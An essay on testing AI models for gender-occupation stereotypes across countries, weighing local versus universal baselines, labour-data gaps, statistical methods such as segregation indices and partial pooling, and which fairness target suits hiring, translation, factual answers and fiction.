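A developer in India who tested a model only in English, using a gender key from American labour statistics, would probably detect a tendency to make nurses women and engineers men, because that association appears in many countries and languages. But if the model behaved like those that Kazemi and colleagues tested, the developer would see about 51% male characters in the English scripts and release a product whose Hindi scripts had 84%.

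Translating the test into Hindi might not be enough. Suppose a model makes every character a man, and the key has 20 male-typed and 20 female-typed jobs. Feng and colleagues' formula gives a stereotype score of +1 for each male-typed job and −1 for each female-typed job, which averages to zero. The model would appear free of stereotypes although it never wrote about a woman. The balance score, which needs no gender key, would be −1 and reveal the problem.

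The American key would also still mislabel secretaries unless it were corrected. Even with a corrected key, a test that only asked direct questions could miss the male lean, since in Hindi the same models answered direct questions nearly evenly and showed the lean only when asked for a script.

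## Whether the data can support local standards

To correct an American gender key for India, a tester needs Indian data on who does which jobs, or on what Indians believe about it. The United States publishes figures for hundreds of occupations every year. Many countries publish nothing comparable, and Kazemi and colleagues found no suitable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. Opponents of local standards can therefore object that a standard based on local facts is unusable in countries without this data.

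Supporters of local standards can reply that a lack of Kenyan data doesn't make American data true of Kenya. If testers use one key everywhere because the United States has good statistics, their "universal" benchmark is an American baseline. Gamboa and colleagues cite AraWEAT, an Arabic word-embedding association test whose developers translated American stereotypes from the English version. They also found that nine of the 35 most widely spoken languages, including Swahili and Persian, had only a few bias tests each.

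This reply is an objection to a universal benchmark but not to a universal principle. For example, an invariance test of a hiring tool requires no knowledge of the local workforce. Missing data are a problem only for tests that need a gender key or a local baseline.

### Missing and outdated labour statistics

Most countries' job statistics follow, or can be matched to, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which has four levels of detail. *Global Assessment of Sex-Disaggregated ICT Employment Statistics* (2015), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists software developers under code 2512. Within that code, 2 covers all professionals, 25 covers computing professionals, and 251 covers software developers and analysts.

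A gender key needs data at the three-digit ISCO level or finer for most jobs. One-digit figures are much easier to find, but they put hairdressers in the same group as security guards, and doctors in the same group as engineers. IFC has recent data for 124 countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, but compares occupations only at the one-digit level. It left Armenia, Namibia and Ukraine out of that comparison because they still used the 1988 version of ISCO, which doesn't match the 2008 version closely enough.

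Kujundzic and Pieters (2025) needed three-digit occupation data for *Consistent Segregation Metrics* and obtained it for 39 countries from a large international collection of census records. The censuses range from the United Kingdom's in 1991 to Zimbabwe's in 2012, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States are not included. National statistical offices may have newer figures, but a tester would have to collect them country by country and make the categories match.

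Surveys were also infrequent in some regions when UNCTAD reviewed them in 2015. Every developed economy with a labour force or household survey ran it at least quarterly, but 38% of sub-Saharan African economies with such a survey ran it irregularly.

Even a regular survey may include too few people in a particular job to estimate the share who are women. Suppose a survey of 10,000 workers includes 20 secretaries, eight of them women. The estimated female share is 40%, but the true figure could easily be from about 20% to 60%, so the survey can't show whether most secretaries are men or women.

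### Women's work that surveys miss

Gardner, Walsh and Frosch report in *Engendering informality statistics gaps and opportunities* that more than 60% of the world's employment was informal in 2018. Women in informal work are often domestic workers, home-based workers or unpaid helpers in a family business, and surveys can easily miss these jobs.

An experiment in Sri Lanka found that the choice of questionnaire affected measured employment much more for women than for men. Discenza, Gaddis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Women and Men's Work*, randomly assigned households to either a labour force survey, with follow-up questions for people who at first seemed not to be employed, or a general living-standards survey without such questions. The labour force survey found 22% more employed women but only about 3% more employed men. The people missed by the living-standards survey mostly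 had casual jobs with short hours, helped on family farms or in family businesses, or did other informal work. For women and men together, the gap was 10%, and it fell to 6% after the researchers added follow-up questions to the living-standards survey and changed some of its wording.

Suppose the labour force survey counts 100 women and 100 men in an occupation. If the other survey misses people at the rates in the first round of the experiment, it will count 82 women and 97 men, making the female share 46% instead of 50%. The error would be larger in a job with many family helpers, such as shopkeeping.

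Another problem is that many surveys classify people by the activity that takes up most of their time. *Ticket to ride* (2026), a study of free public transport in India, notes that this undercounts workers, especially women, who often do several things at once. A woman who spends six hours a day on housework and three selling vegetables may not count as a vegetable seller. Time-use surveys avoid this by recording everything a person did over 24 hours. But India's survey uses 165 categories of activity, not occupation, so it can't directly supply a gender key.

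The definition of employment has also changed. In 2013 an international conference of labour statisticians limited it to work for pay or profit, which excludes farming mainly to feed one's own family. Data2X's *ICLS 19 Overarching Report* (2021) warns that this could shrink the measured labour force considerably, and more for women than for men. The World Bank's *Has women's LFP rate in Rwanda fallen from 84% in 2014* cites published figures in which Rwandan women's labour force participation fell to 52% by 2019. The economist Kathleen Beegle, who wrote it, thinks the new definition is the likely cause, though she had not checked the underlying data.

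A change like this can reverse an occupation's apparent gender association even when the same people keep doing the same work. If 100 women and 100 men farm, and 70 of the women and 50 of the men do so mainly for their families, the new definition counts only the other 30 women and 50 men as farmers. The female share falls from 50% to 38%.

Asking people who does a job may avoid some of these errors, since respondents can count women whom the statistics leave out. But respondents can also be wrong about informal work, so the mismatch between the Indian survey and official figures on such work can't show which is wrong.

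### Job titles that don't match

Survey questions use everyday job titles, which may not correspond to official categories. Kazemi and colleagues matched their titles to ISCO "where possible". One question asked about a "handicraft worker, like potter or carpenter", but ISCO classes potters as handicraft workers and carpenters as building workers. If women make most of the pots and men do most of the carpentry, the answer depends on which example a respondent thinks of, and it can't be confirmed with any single official figure.

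International categories can also hide local jobs. A pandit, for example, would come under "religious professionals", together with Christian priests and imams. Even with accurate figures for that category, a tester in India could not work out how many pandits are women.

Grammatical gender adds another source of error. In French and Portuguese, the masculine plural can refer to a group of men or to a mixed group, so *Les médecins sont arrivés* ("the doctors have arrived") leaves unclear whether any of the doctors are women. But research reviewed by Burnel and colleagues suggests that people tend to picture men. In one experiment they cite, French speakers connected even job titles such as "nurse" more readily with "brother" than with "sister" when the title was masculine.

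This matters for the study's ratings because it used the masculine form for all 56 jobs. If, hypothetically, that form lowered every French rating by five points on the scale from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine), correcting for it would move seven jobs, including doctor and writer, from the masculine side of 50 to the feminine side. The study didn't test other forms, so its data can't be used to estimate the real effect. A survey could measure it by giving half the respondents the masculine title and the other half both forms, as in *directeurs et directrices*.

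Grammar is not the only source of gender associations. In *Stereotypically thinking* (Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues, 2024), 317 people rated how feminine and how masculine Polish or English nouns seemed. Polish nouns have grammatical gender and English ones don't, but the researchers found stereotypes in both languages. However, the nouns were words such as "doll" and "engine", which can't refer to a group of women and men, so the study doesn't test whether masculine job titles make people think of men.

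### Who answers, and for whom

The people who answered Kazemi and colleagues' Facebook survey were probably younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots. About half of the Indian respondents answered in English, which only about one in ten Indians speaks. Of the 47 people who answered in Hausa, about 11 (23%) were women. A researcher could give the women's answers more weight to compensate, but each woman's answers would have to count more than three times as much as a man's, so a few unusual answers could change the result.

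The sample may still represent likely chatbot users, which gives a company good reason to care about their answers. Supporters of local standards have less reason to rely on those answers, because they want a society's own views to determine what is fair there, and a society includes people who have never used a chatbot.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not settle whether one country should have one baseline. According to the World Bank, agriculture accounted for 60% of men's employment in rural Nigeria and 12% in the cities, by the older definition of employment. Rural and urban Nigerians see different jobs and may picture different workers when they hear the same job title. The Nigerian average also combines answers in English, Hausa and Yoruba, languages whose speakers mostly live in different parts of the country or have had different schooling.

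Differences within a country could be larger than differences between countries, but there is little direct evidence. None of the international surveys of occupation-gender associations was designed to compare social classes, castes or regions within a country. If Nigeria's national average is a poor guide to what people in Kano or Lagos think, the argument against using an American standard in Nigeria also applies to using a single Nigerian standard in both cities.

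### Why the choice of segregation index matters

Someone might want to compare whole labour markets instead of single jobs, perhaps to argue that a model should portray a more divided workforce in countries that have one. The usual measure is the index of dissimilarity. It starts by classing an occupation as female if women's share of it is higher than their share of the whole workforce. The index is then the proportion of all women who work in female occupations minus the proportion of all men who do:

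$$ID=\frac{F_f}{F}-\frac{M_f}{M}$$

*F* and *M* are the numbers of women and men in work, and the subscript *f* marks those in female occupations. The index is 0 when women and men are spread across occupations in the same way and 1 when they never share an occupation.

Kujundzic and Pieters show the problem with an invented labour market that has two occupations, C and D:

| | Women in C | Men in C | Women in D | Men in D | Index |
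|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0.56 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 70 | 360 | 120 | 0.33 |

The index shows a large drop, 0.23, even though the link between gender and occupation is unchanged. The second row is the first row rescaled, with three times as many women and twice as many men in the workforce, half as many jobs in C and twice as many in D. The odds ratio, which measures the link independently of these totals, is 0.07 in both years.

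Their solution is to rescale one country's table until its totals match another's. A computer adjusts the rows to fit, then the columns, and repeats until both match. The odds ratio stays the same throughout, so any remaining difference between the indices reflects what they call true segregation.

The answer still depends on which country provides the totals. In another of their examples, country A has an index of 0.53 and country B has 0.21. True segregation accounts for 63% of the gap with A's totals but only 30% with B's. They suggest trying several sets of totals and averaging the results.

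The choice of index also affects the earlier question of whether jobs become more divided by gender as countries get richer. Across the 39 countries, income statistically explained 52% of the variation in the ordinary index but only 29 to 33% in the standardised indices. Some of the apparent link between wealth and segregation therefore comes from differences in how many women work and which jobs exist.

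A gender key has a similar problem. In some middle-income countries, women are about 10 to 20% of the workforce, so a key with WinoBias's 50% cutoff might class almost every occupation as male-typed. If women were 20% of all workers and 40% of nurses, the index of dissimilarity would count nursing as a female occupation and a WinoBias-style key would count it as male. Both would use the same accurate figures, so better data wouldn't settle which is right.

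### Partial pooling

When local data exist but are scarce, a tester doesn't have to choose between trusting them completely and ignoring them. Partial pooling averages the local figure with a global one and gives the local figure more weight as the local sample grows:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{local}+(1-w)\times\text{global},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here, *n* is the number of local respondents, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of answers within a country, and τ is the spread of true averages between countries. The local figure gets more weight if countries differ a lot, and less if there are few respondents or they disagree with one another.

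Suppose answers run from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women), with a standard deviation of 0.5 between countries and 1.2 between respondents. The timed test by Borah and colleagues had six respondents for each region. With six respondents, the weight on a country's own average is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.44/6), or about 0.51. With 200, it is about 0.97.

The method works well for an ordinary country, where it stops a few odd answers from producing a strange result. It works badly for a real exception. Suppose people in one country associate secretaries with men, with a true average of −0.6, while the global average is +0.9. Even if the local sample happens to give exactly the right figure, pooling changes it:

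| Local respondents | Weight on local figure | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.51 | +0.13 |
| 30 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 200 | 0.97 | −0.56 |

With six respondents, the pooled estimate is that secretaries are mostly women, so the reversal disappears. Keeping the estimate on the male side would take at least nine respondents, or 52 if the reversal were weaker, with a local average of −0.1.

The reversal disappears because the method, in its usual form, treats the countries' true averages as following a bell curve around the global one. An average of −0.6 is three standard deviations below +0.9, so under that assumption only about one country in 700 would have an average that low. If secretarial work has a different history in South Asia, several neighbouring countries might be exceptions together, and a single bell curve would be the wrong description. A tester could pool India with its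 neighbours instead of the whole world, or estimate a separate spread for each job, but both need data from more countries.

Partial pooling also assumes that the respondents are a random sample, so it allows for the chance errors of a small sample but not for bias in who answers. If 200 urban Facebook users are unrepresentative of their country, their answers still get a weight of 0.97. If most of the surveys behind the global figure come from the United States and Europe, countries with little data will be pulled towards American and European associations, which is what supporters of local standards wanted to avoid.

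### A wrong local baseline or a foreign one

For a gender key, one can compare the two kinds of error by how often each results in the wrong gender for a job. Suppose the true local average for a job is +0.3, a weak association with women. With the same spread of 1.2 between respondents, the average of six local answers would fall on the male side about 27% of the time. For a job at +1.0, this would happen 2% of the time. A key based on the French ratings gave the wrong gender for seven of 56 jobs in Brazil, or about 13%. For weakly gendered jobs, a key from a similar country may therefore be more accurate than a local key based on six people.

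That advantage disappears as the local sample grows. With 200 respondents, the job at +0.3 would almost never fall on the wrong side by chance. But interviewing more people in France would not correct the French key's mistake about Brazilian cooks.

More interviews don't correct every local error either. If a labour survey leaves out women who help in family shops, a larger survey with the same questions will leave them out too. Suppose women are half of a country's shopkeepers but only 30% in its statistics. A model that made 30% of the shopkeepers in its stories women would match the local baseline exactly but still underrepresent women. Local critics may find this error harder to spot than a foreign one, because the figure comes from their own government.

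A foreign baseline harms different people. It gives misleading results for countries where the gender makeup of jobs differs most from that in the country that supplied the data, and developers there may spend money correcting portrayals that were accurate. For example, a developer who trusted the American figures might train a model to replace male Indian secretaries with women and believe that this made it more faithful to India.

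A tester who can't tell which of the two baselines is worse can score the model against both. If both scores lead to the same decision, the tester doesn't need to settle which baseline is right. Otherwise, the tester can ask more local people about the jobs on which the baselines disagree, and leave those jobs out of the score until the answers come in.

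## What a model's output should be compared with

A tester with perfect figures for every country would still have to decide whether a model should match them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women hold 90% of secretarial jobs in country A and 25% in country B, where people believe the figure is 35%. A model writes 100 stories set in B, each with one secretary, and makes 30 of the secretaries women and 70 men.

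| Target | Women per 100 secretaries | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50 | 20 below |
| Female share in B | 25 | 5 above |
| Perceived share in B | 35 | 5 below |
| Counter-stereotypical mix for B | 75, say | 45 below |
| Female share in A, used as a foreign key | 90 | 60 below |

If the target were stories that leave gender out, all 100 would miss it. A tester who tolerates a gap of 10 points would pass the model against the two local figures and fail it against every other target. Choosing between those two figures would take more data, because with 100 stories chance alone can shift the result by about nine points in either direction. Reducing that margin to five points would take more than 300 stories.

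The choice of target also changes which model does better on real output. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two image generators with Finnish labour statistics. In occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs, Ideogram showed women in 98.3% of its images and DALL·E 3 in 46.8%. Ideogram is much closer to the Finnish figures, but DALL·E 3 is about three points from an even split, while Ideogram is 48 points away. Some failures don't depend on the target, though. In occupations that Finnish women and men share about equally, DALL·E 3 showed women in only 3.2% of its images.

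### The case for and against each target

Comparing a model's output with an equal split between men and women requires no local data, and an equal split shows readers that a job is open to everyone. But it can hide exclusion. If a country bans women from mining, readers would not learn of the ban from stories in which half its miners are women.

The even split also has to hold within each job. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested image generators on 75 professions, a third stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither. Google's Imagen 4 showed men in 52% of its images overall. But a model that copied American labour statistics exactly would have averaged about 49%, so an overall figure near half doesn't show that a model avoids stereotypes.

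Matching the local female share keeps a model's output accurate about the country and recognisable to readers there. It can also reveal errors that a parity target hides. In the stereotypically female professions, the 13 generators showed men 22.5% of the time. American men hold only 17% of those jobs, so the images contained slightly too many men, although a parity target would count them as heavily biased towards women. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes. That is true of the stereotypically male professions, where men were 93% of the images and 81% of the workers, but a general bias towards men better fits the results for all three groups of professions.

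The objection to this target is that it copies the effects of past exclusion. The figure can also depend on how a tester matches job titles to employment statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with a figure of 46% women for "cleaner". That figure is an average across American janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. The generators showed women in 8 to 20% of their images of cleaners, which is roughly 9 to 21 points below the share for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the share for housekeeping cleaners.

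The perceived share is useful where official statistics miss informal work or don't exist. It also describes what a local audience finds natural. But beliefs can be wrong, and a model would then get credit for repeating a mistake. In the surveys that compared beliefs with actual shares, people thought jobs were more evenly mixed than they were. Using the perceived share as a target would therefore often lead to a more balanced picture than using the true figures, but only because people were mistaken.

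A counter-stereotypical mix makes sense if readers already meet the stereotype everywhere else and a model could help offset it. The developer then has to decide how far the mix should depart from the stereotype, and people who never asked for the correction may resent it. This target also depends on the gender key more than any other target does. A developer who used A's key in B would make most secretaries men to challenge a stereotype, but would instead reinforce B's stereotype that secretaries are men.

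People may also undo the correction. In Baumler and Daumé's *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), 414 people wrote short English stories, some of them with a program that suggested the next word. For each story, the program's suggestions either followed or contradicted stereotypes about gender and sexuality. Counter-stereotypical suggestions sometimes led to more counter-stereotypical stories, but writers rejected them much more often than stereotypical ones. In every scenario, stereotypical stories remained at least as common as counter-stereotypical ones, even when every suggestion contradicted the stereotype.

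Leaving gender out avoids making a claim that could be wrong, and it has almost no drawback in a factual report or a set of instructions. But a long story without names or pronouns soon becomes awkward, and readers may assume the gender they expect. And if a model never mentions women mechanics, a girl who has never heard of one won't learn from it that they exist.

### Hiring and career advice

The best of these targets depends on the task, and for some tasks none of them is relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests ask about facts, and normative tests ask what someone ought to do. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

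Hiring is a normative task. Suppose a tester runs an invariance test on a tool for choosing secretaries in B. The tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants when they are presented as men, and 260 when the same applicants are presented as women. The tool treats women worse, regardless of whether women hold 25% or 90% of secretary jobs.

The tester should compare the decisions applicant by applicant, because totals can match by coincidence. If a tool shortlisted 40 people only when they were presented as men and 40 others only when they were presented as women, it would shortlist the same number whether all the applicants were presented as men or as women, even though gender had decided 80 cases.

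Using the local share as a target here would cause discrimination. Suppose half the applicants in B are women and all the applicants are equally qualified. A shortlist that matched the local workforce would have one woman for every three men, so each woman would be a third as likely as each man to be shortlisted.

The test assumes that equal applicants deserve equal decisions. That value needs a defence, and the human-rights texts on selection criteria provide one. The test can still miss an unfair rule, like the one on career breaks, or wrongly fail a lawful quota.

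Career advice can go through the same test. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write career plans for imaginary graduates whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. With a neutral prompt, the model favoured male-typed occupations equally for both genders, recommending them to 67.5% of women and of men. When prompted to follow gender stereotypes, it recommended female-typed occupations to 93.5% of the women.

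### Pronouns and translation

The share of women in either job has no bearing on the right answer in the sentence about the overwhelmed physician and the secretary. Testers can even do without a gender key by reporting the gap in accuracy between "he" and "she" for each occupation. If they average the absolute sizes of these gaps, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Chance differences don't cancel either, so testers need enough sentences to tell a real gap from noise.

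Translation is harder when the original leaves gender open. The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". If the surrounding text identifies the doctor as a woman, "she" is correct regardless of any statistic. Otherwise the system has to guess the gender, ask the user or offer both translations.

Local figures are a poor basis for guessing a person's gender. Suppose a system has to translate many such sentences about secretaries in B, where 25% of secretaries are women. Always choosing "he" would be right 75% of the time, the highest accuracy guessing can achieve, but it would mistranslate every sentence about a woman. Choosing "she" at random a quarter of the time would produce the right number of women overall, but it would be right about individuals only 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). No way of guessing gets both the total and the individuals right.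 Wang and colleagues favour giving the user both translations, as Google has done for Turkish.

### Factual questions

If someone asks who usually works as a secretary in B, the right answer is "mostly men". "Women and men equally" would be false, and an answer based on A would be worse. The model should use accurate local figures, or say that there are none. It should use the perceived share only if the question is about what people believe.

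Developers can make these answers less accurate by trying to make a model fair. Wang and colleagues point out that "discriminate" can mean treating groups unjustly or simply telling them apart. For example, American conscription law applies to men but not women, and a model that denies this is wrong. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed treated any difference between groups as a fault.

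Their own benchmark suite has 16,000 questions. In half of them, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. One score, DiffAware, is the proportion of the first half on which a model picks the correct group. The other, CtxtAware, falls when a model also distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of 1,000 questions from the first half, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of 1,000 questions from the second. Its DiffAware score is 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75.

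Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after such an instruction. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so no single instruction improved both scores. The instructions that Kazemi and colleagues tried on scripts failed in a similar way.

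These models are now old, and their scores combine gender with race, religion and other divisions, so the scores don't show how often a current model gets facts about women's work wrong. Four of the eight benchmarks are also explicitly American. However, the distinction between unjust treatment and accurate description doesn't depend on the scores.

### Fiction and images

The right gender for a secretary in a story set in B depends on what the story is for. If the user asks for a woman, the model should write about a woman. If the user wants a realistic picture of a typical office, the share of local secretaries who are women is a reasonable guide. For a school reader meant to broaden children's ideas about work, equal numbers of men and women may be better. When the user gives no purpose, the developer has to choose a default.

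A target such as 25% female secretaries can apply only across a large number of stories, because someone who asks for one story sees one secretary. A model that always picked the more likely gender would make every secretary a man. To match any share between 0 and 100%, the model has to vary the gender from story to story.

Counting characters by gender also does not measure how well a model writes them. Gadhia and colleagues compared stories about women and men with the same job and education. After each of the three later training stages, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content than before the first of those stages. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and the increase was not statistically significant after the other two. A model could therefore write about equal numbers of women and men and still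 write more repetitively about women.

Gender is harder to leave unspecified in an image than in text. A writer can say "the doctor administered the test", but a picture of the doctor usually shows a woman or a man. When *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) gave the image generator Midjourney the names of 67 occupations without mentioning gender, Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11.

In some languages, it is difficult to write a gender-neutral prompt. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) compared English job titles with two German forms, the masculine form traditionally used for everyone and a pair that names both women and men. All three forms produced too many men in science and technology jobs, though the pair reduced the bias. A German user who wants a mixed set of engineers may therefore have to ask for one explicitly.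 A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by having the model show a group, or only a worker's hands.

### Whether portrayals change what people believe

The choice of default matters much more if stories and pictures affect people. The best experimental evidence that they do comes from Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They asked 423 Americans to search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations, then rate each job from −1 (female) to +1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. People who searched for pictures gave ratings on average 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. The ratings of those who searched for text did not differ from the control group's, perhaps because much of the text left gender out.

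That effect is small, and people gave their ratings right after searching. Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study in which image results shifted people's estimates of an occupation's gender mix by about 7%. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After seeing AI-generated images, 85% of which showed White men, they chose White men 38% of the time, up from 32%. They chose men of any race about 58% of the time, up from about 54%, so the effect on gender alone was smaller. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

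Models can also influence what people write. Hossain and colleagues asked 123 students in Bangladesh to write a career plan for an imaginary graduate. Of those given a deliberately stereotyped assistant, 71% recommended a job that matched the graduate's gender, compared with 45% of those without AI and 39% of those given a neutral assistant. None of the students with the stereotyped assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. But the students may have copied its ideas without changing their own beliefs. The researchers also had to classify the jobs with American figures because Bangladesh publishes none in enough detail.

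Evidence of lasting effects is weaker. *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation* describes a study of villages in five Indian states between 2001 and 2003. After cable television arrived, women's attitudes became more egalitarian and fewer girls dropped out of school. But television brought much more than new portrayals of women, and the researchers were unsure of the mechanism. *Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides?* cites research in which reserving village council seats for women influenced aspirations in India, but that research concerned actual leaders who held power, not portrayals of women.

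The experiments are better evidence against exaggerating stereotypes than for reversing them. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes*, children who heard stereotyped stories associated maths with boys more strongly than a control group did. Children who heard counter-stereotypical stories had weaker associations than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

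Accurate output may also improve people's own judgements. In the experiments on feedback loops, people became better at judging the direction of moving dots themselves after working with an accurate algorithm. If the same is true of occupations, showing the real share of women could correct people who underestimate it. In B, where people believe that 35% of secretaries are women, it would instead show them that the share is lower than they thought.

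A model that showed people what they already believed could help keep those beliefs in place. In a country where women are trying to enter an occupation, that favours the people who want to keep them out. Local systems can already have this effect. According to *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, image searches for "person" returned about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey, where gender inequality was high, and about 50% men in Iceland and Finland.

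Not every report of such a regional pattern is sound. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match words. Using pictures from nine regions, they found a larger gender difference for job words in South Asia (0.09) than in North America (0.02), and linked such differences to national inequality. But their measure subtracts women's total score from men's, so a model that stereotyped both genders equally would score zero. If we instead add how much CLIP favoured male-typed jobs for men's pictures to how much it favoured female-typed jobs for women's, their published averages give 0.15 for South Asia and 0.16 for North America.

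### Who should choose

Kazemi and colleagues think policymakers, the organisations that deploy a model and the communities it affects should choose the target, and should do so deliberately and in public. These groups will often disagree.

Developers have to choose a default, because a model must produce something when the user gives no instructions. They can also test the result, which most users can't. But a handful of companies would then decide how people in distant countries see their own workforce. A state has a better claim to speak for its citizens, and it may have treaty duties to combat stereotypes. But some states have barred women from hundreds of jobs, and a government that sets quotas for characters in fiction threatens free expression.

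In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that users should choose the target. In their system, someone who wants pictures of doctors can choose equal numbers, national or global statistics, or a mix of their own. A language model looks up any figures it needs and cites its sources, and the system then requests pictures in those proportions. It measures the error by adding up the squared differences between the target and output proportions. For the secretaries in B, the error would be 0.005 against the local share (0.05² + 0.05²), 0.08 against equal numbers and 0.72 against A's figures. Their experiments mainly concerned skin tone, but the method also works for gender.

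The advantage is that everyone can see which target the user chose. Nizam and Davis don't claim that the target will be a good one, and the choice also affects people other than the user. An advertiser may choose all-male mechanics for a poster that thousands of girls will see. Many users will never change the settings, so whoever sets the default still makes most of the decisions.

Workers bear the consequences most directly, and they know which portrayals are insulting or out of date. But a panel of B's current secretaries would be three-quarters men, some of whom might like the job's image as it is. The panel would also have to include women who wanted the job and didn't get it, or who never applied.

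Who has the strongest claim to choose the standard therefore depends on the task. An employer should not be able to choose a hiring tool that favours men, because the applicants bear the consequences. When the task is to report a labour statistic, nobody's preference can change the figure. For fiction, the developer could sensibly publish a default after consulting workers in the country, and users could override it in their own stories.

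### What remains in dispute

Supporters of local standards, of human rights and of one principle applied to local facts can agree on three points without settling what is fair. A's key is not a suitable measure of secretaries in B, a pronoun's meaning depends on the sentence, and a factual answer about B should use B's own figures.

They may accept the same stories for different reasons. A supporter of local standards can approve of 30 women among 100 secretaries because that share is close to what people in B see or believe. The human-rights texts set no number for fiction, so their supporters can accept that share too, as long as the model will write about a woman secretary when asked and doesn't suggest that the job is unsuitable for her. Someone who wants one principle everywhere might choose "portray each country accurately" and accept the share, or choose "portray women and men equally"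 and reject it.

The conflict is sharpest if most people in B think employers should prefer men. A supporter of local standards who defers to that majority would have to allow a hiring tool that preferred men. Supporters of a human-rights standard, or of one principle of equal opportunity everywhere, would reject the tool even if all its figures about B were correct.
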